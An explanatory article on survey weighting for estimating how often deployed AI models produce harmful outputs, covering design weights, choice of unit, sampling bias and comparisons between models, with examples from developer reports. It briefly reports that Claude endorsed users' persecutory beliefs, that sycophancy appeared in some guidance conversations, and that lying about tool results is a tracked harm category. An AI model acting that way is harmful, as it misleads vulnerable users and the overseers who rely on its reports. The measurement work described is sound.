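# Survey weighting for estimating how often deployed AI models produce harmful outputs

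## Harm rates, conversation logs and unequal chances of selection

Survey weighting is a statistical method for estimating something about a population from a sample in which some members were more likely to be selected than others. Statisticians use it mostly for surveys of households and businesses, but it applies just as well to the logs of a deployed AI model. Developers and auditors want to know a model's *harm rate*, the share of its production traffic (real user conversations, as opposed to test prompts) that meets a written definition of harmful output. They estimate it by labelling a sample of logged conversations as harmful or not. The sample often favours conversations that a classifier or a user has already flagged, so 10% of it may be harmful when only 0.25% of production traffic is. Weighting can correct for this if the developer or auditor knows how strongly the sampling favoured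 flagged conversations.

### Why developers work from samples

The logs are too big for people to read in full. In 2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. AI models can do some of the reading, and small jobs are cheap. In *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its Claude models, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81 with the models of 2024. At that price a billion conversations would still cost nearly half a million dollars, and the run would produce summaries and topic clusters rather than a careful judgement of each conversation against a policy.

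A label that people will rely on takes more work. Social media companies faced this problem first, because they had to estimate how often users saw posts that broke the rules. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people reviewed every sampled item, and a third broke any tie. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company had begun to use AI in the measurement. Pinterest went further by using a judge, a language model that labels the sampled items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge cut labelling time about fifteenfold and cost more than tenfold compared with human review alone. Judges make their own mistakes, which weighting does not remove, but they make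 a daily estimate affordable.

Labelling also intrudes on privacy, because users put personal and commercial secrets into these conversations. Tamkin and colleagues point out that reading them can also distress the reviewers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in force since June 2026, covers organisations that previously had the company keep no logs and now want to use its most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations retained under this policy. Human reviewers get access only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. Such a rule protects users, but it also makes the conversations that already looked bad the easiest to label.

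Harmful outputs are also rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured harm rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT traffic, counting assistant turns (single replies by the model). They found 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content and 110.2 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 turns. A team that labelled 4,000 randomly chosen turns would expect to find four or five cases of disallowed sexual content and would most likely find no self-harm cases. It would need to label about 2.7 million turns to expect a hundred self-harm cases.

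One way to estimate the rate of rare failures is to draw a very large uniform sample. Williams and colleagues did so, with roughly 700,000 sampled items for GPT-5.4 alone. But they note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million. For such cases, they propose oversampling likely failures and then correcting for the skew.

### The vocabulary of survey sampling

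Survey statisticians start from a *finite population*, a complete set of units numbered 1 to N. Here a unit might be an assistant turn, a conversation or a user. Give each unit i an outcome yᵢ, equal to 1 if the unit is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is then simply

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

The *sampling frame* is the list of logged units from which the sampler can draw. Ideally it matches the population, but in practice it tends to be smaller. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

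A *sampling design* assigns a probability to every sample that could come out of the frame. The *inclusion probability* of a unit, written π, is the chance that the unit ends up in the sample, and *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) derives it from the design by adding up the probabilities of all the samples that contain the unit. Suppose a log holds only three conversations, A, B and C, and the sampler will draw two of them. The design picks A and B with probability 0.5, A and C with probability 0.3, and B and C with probability 0.2. Conversation A belongs to the first two pairs, so its inclusion probability is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For B the sum is 0.7 and for C it is 0.5. (The three add up to 2, the size of the sample, as they must whenever the size is fixed.)

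A frame of N units has 2^N possible samples, so nobody could write out the whole design for a real log. But the inclusion probabilities are enough to estimate a rate, and the probabilities that pairs of units appear together in the sample are enough to work out the estimate's precision. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) applies the same definitions to the machine-learning problem of choosing which data points to label when labels are scarce.

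The *design weight* of a unit is one divided by its inclusion probability. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains the weight intuitively as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. A conversation with a one-in-fifty chance of selection has a weight of 50, so it represents itself and 49 unsampled conversations.

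Most designs for harm measurement divide the log into *strata*, non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole frame, such as flagged and unflagged conversations. If a stratum holds 10,000 conversations and the sampler draws 500 at random, every conversation in that stratum has an inclusion probability of 500/10,000, or 0.05, and a weight of 20. The appeal of stratifying is that the sampler can choose a different fraction in each stratum.

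The approach so far is *design-based inference*, which treats the logged outcomes as fixed. Each conversation in last week's log either met the definition of harm or did not, and only the selection of conversations is random. *Model-based inference* assigns a probability distribution to the outcomes, fits a model to the labelled conversations and uses it to predict the unlabelled ones. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) argues for a Bayesian version of model-based inference and describes the dispute between the two sides. Design-based statisticians object to assumptions such as independent and identically distributed units, which ignore how the sample was drawn. Model-based statisticians answer that their models are flexible enough to take the design and its weights into account. The design-based approach has a practical advantage for conversation logs, because the developer's code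 sets the inclusion probabilities and they are therefore known exactly, whereas nobody has a well-tested theory of how harmful conversations arise.

### Where unequal chances come from

Unequal chances of selection most commonly arise because a team deliberately sends reviewers a large share of the conversations its classifier flags as suspicious and a small share of the rest. This is sensible because most of the harm is in the flagged conversations, but skipping the rest or counting flags as labels would be a mistake. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Anthropic's safety classifiers against a random sample of traffic from late 2024, they found that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. In Pinterest's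 system, a risk score (a classifier's rating of how likely an item is to be harmful) raises the item's chance of selection but never decides its label, and the estimator corrects for the unequal chances by dividing by each item's probability of selection.

User reports over-represent some conversations in much the same way, but they are harder to handle. Dobi and colleagues give three reasons why reports alone are incomplete: people under-report many harms, some users do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories get too few reports to analyse. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The second reason seems to be a particular problem for chatbots, because the person who receives a harmful answer often asked for it. Nobody sets the probability that a user presses the report button, so a sample made up only of reports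 has no design weights. If the developer instead treats "reported" as a stratum and samples at random from both reported and unreported conversations, it can calculate design weights.

Quotas produce unequal chances of selection even when the team isn't looking for harm. Suppose a team labels 1,000 conversations in each language, and the week's log holds 600,000 in English and 3,000 in Welsh. Each labelled English conversation then represents 600 in the log, and each Welsh one represents 3. Quotas by product or period have the same effect. Williams and colleagues drew about 200,000 conversations from each of three deployments that lasted for different lengths of time. OpenAI builds its public Signals dataset, which tracks what people use ChatGPT for, from a fixed 100,000 messages a month. Some days within a month were over-represented because the company's logging changed over time, so it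 corrects for this with a weight for each day. Those weights never exceed 1.5, whereas weights in harm measurement can reach the hundreds.

Retention rules are easier to overlook because they affect selection before anybody draws a sample. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists several retention periods for its consumer products. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If an automated system flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years, and if the user sent feedback about it, such as a thumbs-down, for five years. A uniform sample of what remains of last year's log will therefore tend to overrepresent chats that were flagged or drew feedback. The difference is greater for organisations under the covered-models policy. Anthropic deletes their data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires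 the company to keep it, so an ordinary conversation from June has no chance of entering a September sample, and weighting cannot correct for its absence.

Test sets that developers build from past failures are an extreme case of unequal selection. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of production prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in this set, while Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns of real traffic, a rate about 330 times lower. The distortion differs by category, so dividing every rate by 330 would not correct it. On the selected prompts, the model failed two and a half times as often for violence as for sexual content (16.9% against 6.7%), but in production sexual content was eight times as common as violence.

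### A week of one million conversations

In a hypothetical week, users hold 1,000,000 conversations with a model. A classifier flags 10,000 of them, of which 2,000 (20%) are harmful. Of the 990,000 it does not flag, 495 (0.05%) are harmful. The true harm rate is (2,000 + 495) / 1,000,000, or 0.2495%.

The developer does not know this and has the budget for 4,000 labels. If reviewers labeled 4,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole week, they would expect to find about ten harmful ones. They label 2,000 from each group instead.

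| | Flagged | Unflagged | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations in the log | 2,000 | 495 | 2,495 |
| Conversations labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Inclusion probability π | 1/5 | 1/495 | |
| Design weight 1/π | 5 | 495 | |
| Harmful cases expected among the labels | 400 | 1 | 401 |

On average, the sample would contain 400 harmful conversations among the 2,000 flagged ones (20%) and 1 among the 2,000 unflagged ones (0.05%), though an actual sample could easily contain no harmful unflagged conversations, or three. The expected raw share of harmful cases is 401/4,000, or 10.0%. This is about forty times the true rate because half the sample comes from a group that makes up one percent of the traffic. If the team had labelled 3,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 unflagged ones, the expected raw share would have risen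 to about 15% with no change in the model.

To correct it, multiply each harmful case by its design weight:

400 × 5 + 1 × 495 = 2,000 + 495 = 2,495.

That is the estimated number of harmful conversations in the week, and dividing it by the 1,000,000 in the log gives the true rate, 0.2495%. (The weight of an unflagged conversation and the number of harmful unflagged conversations are both 495 because the sample happens to be just large enough to expect one harmful unflagged conversation.) The rate can also be calculated by stratum. Flagged conversations make up 1% of the traffic and 20% of them are harmful, while unflagged conversations make up 99% and 0.05% of them are harmful, so the overall rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.05% = 0.2495%.

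A more cautious approach is to keep the groups separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, does this for a different kind of rare case, user turns that require memory of earlier exchanges. Its proportional sample contained only 40 of them, so the benchmark adds a separate stratum of 364 for comparing models. It calculates every rate that describes the traffic from the proportional sample alone, on the grounds that a pooled figure would describe neither group. This rule is sound when the alternative is raw pooling, and it avoids the 10.0% mistake. However, the extra labels then contribute nothing to the rate, and in the million-conversation week the estimate would leave out nearly all the harmful cases that the reviewers found.

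Weighting keeps those labels usable and requires little extra information. The weights of 5 and 495 came from four counts: how many conversations each group held and how many the reviewers drew from each. None of these counts depends on which conversations were harmful, and the developer has all of them on the day of the draw. They are easy to lose, because a spreadsheet of 4,000 labels looks complete without them.

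## Turns, conversations and users give different harm rates

The developer counted conversations in the million-conversation week, but it could just as well have counted single replies or users. Each unit gives a different harm rate from the same log, so a team has to choose the unit before it calculates weights.

Suppose the log holds T assistant turns, in C conversations, from U users. As before, yᵢ is 1 for a harmful turn and 0 for any other. Similarly, let hⱼ equal 1 if conversation j contains at least one harmful turn, and let gₖ equal 1 if user k received at least one in any conversation. Then

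turn rate = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T

conversation rate = (h₁ + … + h_C) / C

user rate = (g₁ + … + g_U) / U.

Harm rates per turn, per conversation and per user can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 users hold 5,000 conversations with 50,000 turns, and 50 of those turns are harmful. The turn rate is 0.1% however those harmful turns are distributed. If each harmful turn goes to a different user, the conversation rate is 1% and the user rate is 5%. If all 50 occur in one long conversation, the conversation rate is 0.02% and the user rate is 0.1%.

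Changing the unit can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of factual errors, gives rates for both single claims and whole responses. The o3 model had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a higher share of responses containing a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per response and so had more chances to make an error.

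The right unit depends on what the rate is for. The turn rate suits a comparison of two models, since longer conversations alone do not raise it. Estimating how many people a product has exposed to harm requires the user rate. Conversations are the natural unit for harm that builds up gradually. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations in which Claude, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, endorsed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted. A reviewer who saw those replies one at a time might judge many of them harmless, so for this kind of harm the label hⱼ has to come from reading the whole conversation.

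A user rate also needs a time window. If someone sends 50 messages a week and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 4.9% in a week and 93% in a year. In practice, harmful replies cluster in certain users and topics, so the user rate would rise more slowly, but a weekly user rate still cannot be compared with a yearly one.

### Equal chances for messages are unequal chances for users

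Suppose a team draws each message in the log independently with probability 1%, and labels the model's reply to it. Every turn then has the same inclusion probability, and the raw share of harmful turns in the sample is a fair estimate of the turn rate. The users behind those turns had very unequal chances. A user with n messages enters the sample unless the draw misses all n of them, so

π = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

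For a user with one message this is 1%. For a user with 200 messages it is 86.6%.

Sampling conversations causes the same problem, and removing repeat users afterwards does not fix it. For a study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and "filtered for unique users", which left about 639,000. If the initial draw took 10% of all conversations and the filter kept one at random for each user, somebody with a single conversation would have a 10% chance of being in the final sample. Somebody with 30 would have a 95.8% chance, but each of those 30 conversations would have only a 3.2% chance. Neither users nor conversations would have an equal chance of selection, although a developer that counts each user's conversations can calculate the weights for either.

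This matters if heavy users get different answers from other users. Willison (2026) quotes the study's finding that sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. If the people who return most often to talk about a relationship also get sycophantic answers most often, the share across all guidance conversations would be higher than 9%.

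### Estimating how many users ever met harm

A message sample can give a badly wrong estimate of how many users had a harmful turn, even if the team correctly weights each sampled user by 1/π and adds up the weights of those with a harmful turn in the sample. The team has seen only a few of each heavy user's messages and may have missed the harmful ones.

In a hypothetical month, 90,000 light users send one message each and 10,000 heavy users send 200 each. One turn in a thousand is harmful in both groups, and no user gets more than one harmful turn. The team samples 1% of the messages.

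| | Light users | Heavy users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Assistant turns | 90,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,090,000 |
| Users with a harmful turn | 90 | 2,000 | 2,090 |
| Users expected in the sample | 900 | 8,660 | 9,560 |
| Harmful turns expected in the sample | 0.9 | 20 | 20.9 |
| User weight 1/π | 100 | 1.155 | |
| Estimated users with a harmful turn | 90 | 23 | 113 |

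The true user rate is 2.09%, and the weighted estimate is 0.11%. The method works for light users because their one sampled message is everything they sent. A heavy user who received a harmful reply will very probably be in the sample, but that reply has only a 1% chance of being included. Otherwise, the team records the user as unharmed or never sees the user. The weight of 1.155 adjusts for heavy users missing from the sample, but not for the unread messages of sampled users.

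If the team labelled every message from every sampled user, the weighted estimate would be right. This would also be very expensive, because the 8,660 heavy users sent about 1.73 million messages, most of the log.

Two-stage sampling requires far fewer labels. The team first draws users with probabilities it sets, then draws messages from those users. To estimate the user rate, it takes all of their messages. In this example, a 2% draw of users would yield about 1,800 light and 200 heavy users, who sent 41,800 messages in total. The team would expect to find 41.8 users with a harmful turn among the 2,000, or 2.09%. A judge can label 41,800 turns without much difficulty. The team can also draw heavy users at a higher rate than light ones if it applies the matching design weights.

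The same sample gives the turn rate. A message's inclusion probability is the product of the probabilities at the two stages:

π(message) = π(user) × π(message, given that its user was drawn).

To estimate the turn rate with fewer labels, the team can read only some of each user's messages, although turns from one user tend to resemble each other and so add less precision than the same number from different people. For the user rate, this shortcut gives an estimate that is too low, because reviewers miss some users who received harmful replies. If they read 20 randomly chosen messages of a heavy user's 200, they have a 10% chance of finding a single harmful reply and about a 41% chance of finding at least one of five. The team can't correct for the misses without knowing how many harmful replies each user received, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

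### OpenAI's shares of users and messages

The best-known figures that set users beside messages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

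These figures describe what users' conversations contain. None of them is a harm rate, because a message from someone in a crisis may get an excellent reply.

If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everybody else, the gap between the columns implies that roughly one in seven of their messages shows such signs. Because the published figures are heavily rounded, the true share could be anywhere from one in fifteen to nearly one in four. The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide row because its two columns use different definitions. The user figure counts explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit indicators and ideation.

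Adding the three user shares also counts some people more than once, because OpenAI warned in a footnote that some users show more than one kind of sign. Gizmodo added them to get "nearly three million people". With about 800 million weekly users, the number of people in at least one group could be as low as 1.2 million, if the largest group contained the other two.

OpenAI called these shares initial estimates that might "change materially", and explained that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful fraction of the real cases. It gave no sample size, sampling method or error bars. It also did not say whether it had checked all of a user's messages for the week. If it checked only some, the user shares are too low because they leave out users whose relevant messages went unchecked.

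OpenAI gave only relative changes for the replies themselves. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made responses that fell short of its guidelines 65% less common for mental health emergencies and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. The post does not give the starting rates, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It reports that the new model complied with the guidelines on 91% of a set of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations. But as with the Challenging Prompts, OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong, so this result does not give a harm rate either.

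### What developers have published since

OpenAI later measured a per-turn harm rate for GPT-5.4 of 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 turns. This rate is hard to connect with the 2025 figures because the models and definitions differ. Dividing it by the 2025 figure of 50 messages per 100,000 with suicidal indicators would not reliably give the share of vulnerable users' messages that got a bad answer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the share in distress.

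Anthropic has published rates by conversation. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. This is closer to a harm rate than OpenAI's shares of users in distress, since it concerns what the model did. The paper also reports that about one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, a figure more like OpenAI's. It projects that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Over a month, the number of users involved could be much smaller than the number of such conversations if the same users keep coming back.

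Sharma and colleagues could not count those people because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Outside researchers face a similar limit. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that each study in its pilot programme draws its own random sample from its own period, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies. The company would revisit its privacy assessment if it supported research that followed users over time. A weekly user rate requires less than that, since the developer could link each user's conversations internally and release only the final count.

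*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of conversations per year in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm among American users who seek support.

Published figures that are compared with each other often differ in both unit and definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions, and suggests that differing definitions may explain the gap. In the 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations it examined, 0.21% concerned mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one. But the survey counted teenagers who had ever used chatbots as companions, while OpenAI counted messages,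 so part of the gap would remain even under the same definition.

### Severity weights are a value choice

A harm rate counts a mildly bad reply and a disastrous one equally. Some teams will want a number that doesn't, and the usual way is to give each harmful unit a *severity weight*, written s, and add up the weights instead of the cases. From a sample, the average severity per logged unit is then

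(sum of sᵢ / πᵢ over the sampled units) / N,

where N is the number of units in the log and s is 0 for harmless ones. Severity weights and design weights both multiply a case in this formula, which makes them easy to confuse. The design weight 1/π records how the team drew the sample, and anyone with the sampling code can check it. The severity weight expresses how bad somebody thinks an outcome is, and no sampling record can show that it is correct.

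Suppose model A produces 100 mild and 2 severe failures per 100,000 turns, and model B produces 40 mild and 6 severe ones. If a severe failure counts as much as 10 mild ones, A scores 120 and B scores 100, so B is safer. If it counts as much as 20, A scores 140 and B scores 160, so A is safer. The two models tie at a weight of 15. A larger sample would make the four counts more precise, but it would not help anyone choose between 10 and 20.

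It helps to store design weights and severity weights in separate columns. A team may well sample suspected severe cases more heavily, which gives those cases small design weights, and someone who mistook these for severity weights would conclude that the worst failures matter least. If a team stores only the product of the two weights, nobody can later recover the plain harm rate or try different severity weights.

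A developer can also publish a separate rate for each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights, such as counting one severe failure as 20 mild ones. Sharma and colleagues rate every conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, with a written description of each level. For mental health, McBain and colleagues similarly recommend separate figures for crises, conversations framed in clinical terms and broader emotional conversations.

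## When the unweighted harm rate is biased

Leaving out the design weights biases the harm rate when a unit's chance of selection is correlated with whether it is harmful. In the million-conversation week, the raw share of harmful cases was forty times too high. Some designs with equally uneven chances of selection give a raw share that is right on average, because in those designs the chance of selection is unrelated to harm.

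### The bias is a covariance

Let Rᵢ equal 1 if unit i enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The unweighted harm rate is the number of harmful units in the sample divided by the sample size:

(R₁y₁ + … + R_N y_N) / (R₁ + … + R_N).

Over many repeated draws, Rᵢ averages the inclusion probability πᵢ. Writing Σ for a sum over all N units in the log, the top of the fraction averages Σπᵢyᵢ and the bottom averages Σπᵢ. If the design fixes the sample size, the bottom never changes and the unweighted rate averages exactly

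Σπᵢyᵢ / Σπᵢ.

If the sample size varies from draw to draw, this is an approximation, and a very good one for samples of thousands.

In this average each unit counts in proportion to its chance of selection, whereas in the true harm rate, ȳ, every unit counts equally. To find the gap, divide the top and bottom by N and write π̄ for the mean inclusion probability:

bias = (mean of πy) / π̄ − ȳ = (mean of πy − π̄ȳ) / π̄ = Cov(π, y) / π̄.

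The last step uses the definition of covariance as the mean of a product minus the product of the means. The covariance is positive if harmful units are more likely to be selected than harmless ones, and negative if they are less likely.

In the million-conversation week, π̄ is 4,000/1,000,000, or 0.004. The mean of πy is the expected number of harmful cases in the sample divided by the size of the log, 401/1,000,000, or 0.000401. Then

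Cov(π, y) = 0.000401 − 0.004 × 0.002495 = 0.000391,

and dividing by 0.004 gives a bias of 0.0978, or 9.78 percentage points. This is the gap between the raw 10.03% and the true 0.25%.

The bias can also be expressed in odds. The odds of harm in the sample equal the odds in the log multiplied by the ratio of the average π of harmful units to the average π of harmless ones. In the example, harmful conversations had a 16.1% chance of selection on average and harmless ones a 0.36% chance, so the odds of harm were about 45 times as high in the sample as in the log. Doubling every inclusion probability would leave that ratio, and the bias, unchanged.

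Statisticians call selection *informative* if its probability is related to the outcome even after accounting for the variables in the analysis. A plain harm rate involves no other variables, so selection is informative for it whenever the covariance is not zero. If the developer reports separate rates for flagged and unflagged conversations, selection is no longer informative, because all conversations within a group had the same chance of being selected. Both rates are then unbiased without weights.

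### Why a larger sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a closely related formula for the error of a single sample, however it came about. If f is the fraction of the population in the sample, then

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

ρ is the correlation between being in the sample (R) and the outcome (y). Meng calls it the *data defect correlation* and uses it to measure data quality. The middle term measures data quantity and shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome and measures the difficulty of the problem, since one observation would be enough if the outcome never varied. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample with correctly recorded outcomes. Averaging it over repeated draws gives the covariance formula.

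For a sample with exactly the expected 401 harmful cases, the product of the three terms is 0.1242 × 15.78 × 0.0499 = 0.0978. A correlation of 0.12 would look weak in most research, but here it puts the raw estimate off by 9.8 percentage points. A team that labelled one random conversation and reported either 0% or 100% would have a root-mean-square error of only 5.0 points. Because harm is rare, a correlation of about 0.003 would double the estimated harm rate at this sample size.

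Meng's main example was the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated that, in a large online survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, the raw answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

Larger samples make the error harder to notice. Suppose the developer labels 20,000 conversations instead of 4,000, again half from each group, including every flagged one. The expected raw rate is still 10.03%, but the usual 95% confidence interval shrinks from roughly 9.1–11.0% to 9.6–10.4%. The developer becomes more confident in a number that is forty times the true rate, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

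Any further labels have to come from unflagged conversations, so the bias starts to fall, but only slowly. If the developer labelled half the log, all 10,000 flagged conversations and 490,000 others, the expected raw rate would be 0.449%, still 80% too high. By Meng's measure, the estimate from those 500,000 labels would be about as accurate as one from 625 randomly chosen labels.

Meng points out that nobody can work out ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. Researchers need an outside benchmark, such as an election result. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) used such benchmarks to estimate the defect in a very large COVID-19 survey. Developers have no official count of harmful replies to use as a benchmark, but if they recorded the inclusion probabilities, they can estimate the bias by subtracting the weighted rate from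 the unweighted one.

### When unequal chances do no damage

If every unit has the same chance of selection, π is constant, so its covariance with any variable is zero. The unweighted rate is then right on average for every kind of harm, although any one sample's rate can be off by chance.

Language quotas can also leave the raw rate unbiased. If a team labels 1,000 conversations in each language from a log with 600,000 in English and 3,000 in Welsh, a Welsh conversation is 200 times as likely to be selected as an English one. If 0.2% of conversations are harmful in both languages, the raw rate is still 0.2% on average, because a conversation's chance of selection is unrelated to whether it is harmful. But if the Welsh rate is 1% and the English rate stays at 0.2%, the true overall rate is 0.204% and the expected raw rate is 0.6%, about three times too high.

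The same 2,000 labels could therefore give the right rate for hateful replies, if these were equally common in both languages, but the wrong rate for bad medical advice. Meng argues that the quality of any dataset depends on the question it is used to answer, so no dataset is simply "representative".

Oversampling long conversations is trickier because its effect depends on whether the harm rate is measured per turn or per conversation. Suppose a log holds 90,000 conversations with 2 assistant turns and 10,000 with 20 turns, and every turn has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 0.2% of the short conversations and 2% of the long ones will contain a harmful turn, so the true conversation rate is about 0.38%. If a team picks turns at random and reads the whole conversation around each one, a long conversation is ten times as likely to be selected as a short one. The raw conversation rate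 is then about 1.14%, three times the true rate, because the sample overrepresents long conversations, which are more likely to contain a harmful turn.

The turn rate from the same transcripts is unbiased, since a turn in a long conversation is no more likely to be harmful than one in a short conversation. If harm built up over the course of a conversation, the raw turn rate would also be too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated users meant to catch problems that may emerge only in long exchanges. The team could avoid this bias by counting only the turn it originally picked from each conversation, because every turn in the log had the same chance of being picked.

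### Comparing two models or two weeks

It is tempting to think that a skewed sample is good enough for comparing models, as long as both face the same prompts. If y_A and y_B are the outcomes for models A and B on the same prompt, the bias in the raw difference is

Cov(π, y_A − y_B) / π̄.

This is zero if the gap between the models is unrelated to the chance of selection, for example if the gap is the same on the prompts the sample favours as on the rest. Often the two are related. Suppose the developer has model B answer the prompts from the 4,000 conversations sampled from the million-conversation week. Model B is much better on flagged prompts and somewhat worse on the others.

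| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to flagged prompts | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful replies to unflagged prompts | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Expected raw rate in the sample | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| True rate in the log | 0.25% | 0.30% |

The raw comparison makes B look twice as safe, but in real traffic B would produce 19% more harmful replies. If B instead halved the rate in both groups, the raw ratio of two to one would be correct, but the raw difference would be about 5 percentage points when the true difference is 0.12 percentage points.

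Comparisons between models are least fair when the prompts were chosen because one of the models failed on them. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on one prompt in a thousand. Each model always fails on the same prompts, but the two models' failures are unrelated. If a team tests both models on 500 prompts on which the older one failed, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on almost none, although the two are equally safe.

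OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) may show a milder version of this effect. It compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on prompts that OpenAI built around its existing models' weak answers. On these prompts, the share of unsafe answers about mental health fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a 90% reduction, while OpenAI estimated that the update reduced bad mental health answers by 65% overall. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 95% on the selected prompts and about 80% overall. The selected-prompt and overall figures also use different definitions of a bad answer, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

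Sampling conversations that users flagged can also bias a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. On these, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.4 wrote some of the flagged answers, the comparison is biased against it because those conversations were selected for its errors.

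Like a comparison between models, a week-to-week change in the raw rate is right only if the bias stays the same. Suppose the developer installs a more precise classifier in the second week. It flags 5,000 conversations instead of 10,000 but still catches 2,000 harmful ones, so 40% of flagged conversations are now harmful. The total number of harmful conversations has not changed. With 2,000 labels from each group, the expected raw rate rises from 10.0% to 20.0%, and a dashboard would show harm doubling. The weights also change, from 5 to 2.5 for flagged conversations and from 495 to 497.5 for the rest, so the weighted rate stays at 0.2495%.

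The raw trend can mislead even if the classifier stays fixed. If the number of flagged conversations doubles to 20,000 while the harm rate within each group stays the same, the true rate rises from 0.25% to 0.45%. The raw rate stays at 10.0% because the team still takes half its sample from flagged conversations.

Meng's correlation is little help in diagnosing such changes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), which responds to criticism of large COVID-19 surveys, notes that the correlation can rise without any change in how people entered the sample. It also argues that the correlation cannot determine whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. For conversation logs, the simplest safeguard is to recalculate the weights every week.

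### OpenAI's deployment-simulation study

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how a uniform sample of real traffic compares with prompts chosen for difficulty. Their method, *deployment simulation*, forecasts a new model's harm rates before its release. They pick user messages uniformly at random from conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades the replies, and the share it labels harmful is the forecast. After the release, they grade real traffic the same way to see how close the forecast was.

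The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of them disallowed content such as hate and self-harm. The other nine included fabricating facts and lying about tool results. Every eligible message had the same chance of selection, so the rates need no weights, at least for the part of ChatGPT's traffic that the study included.

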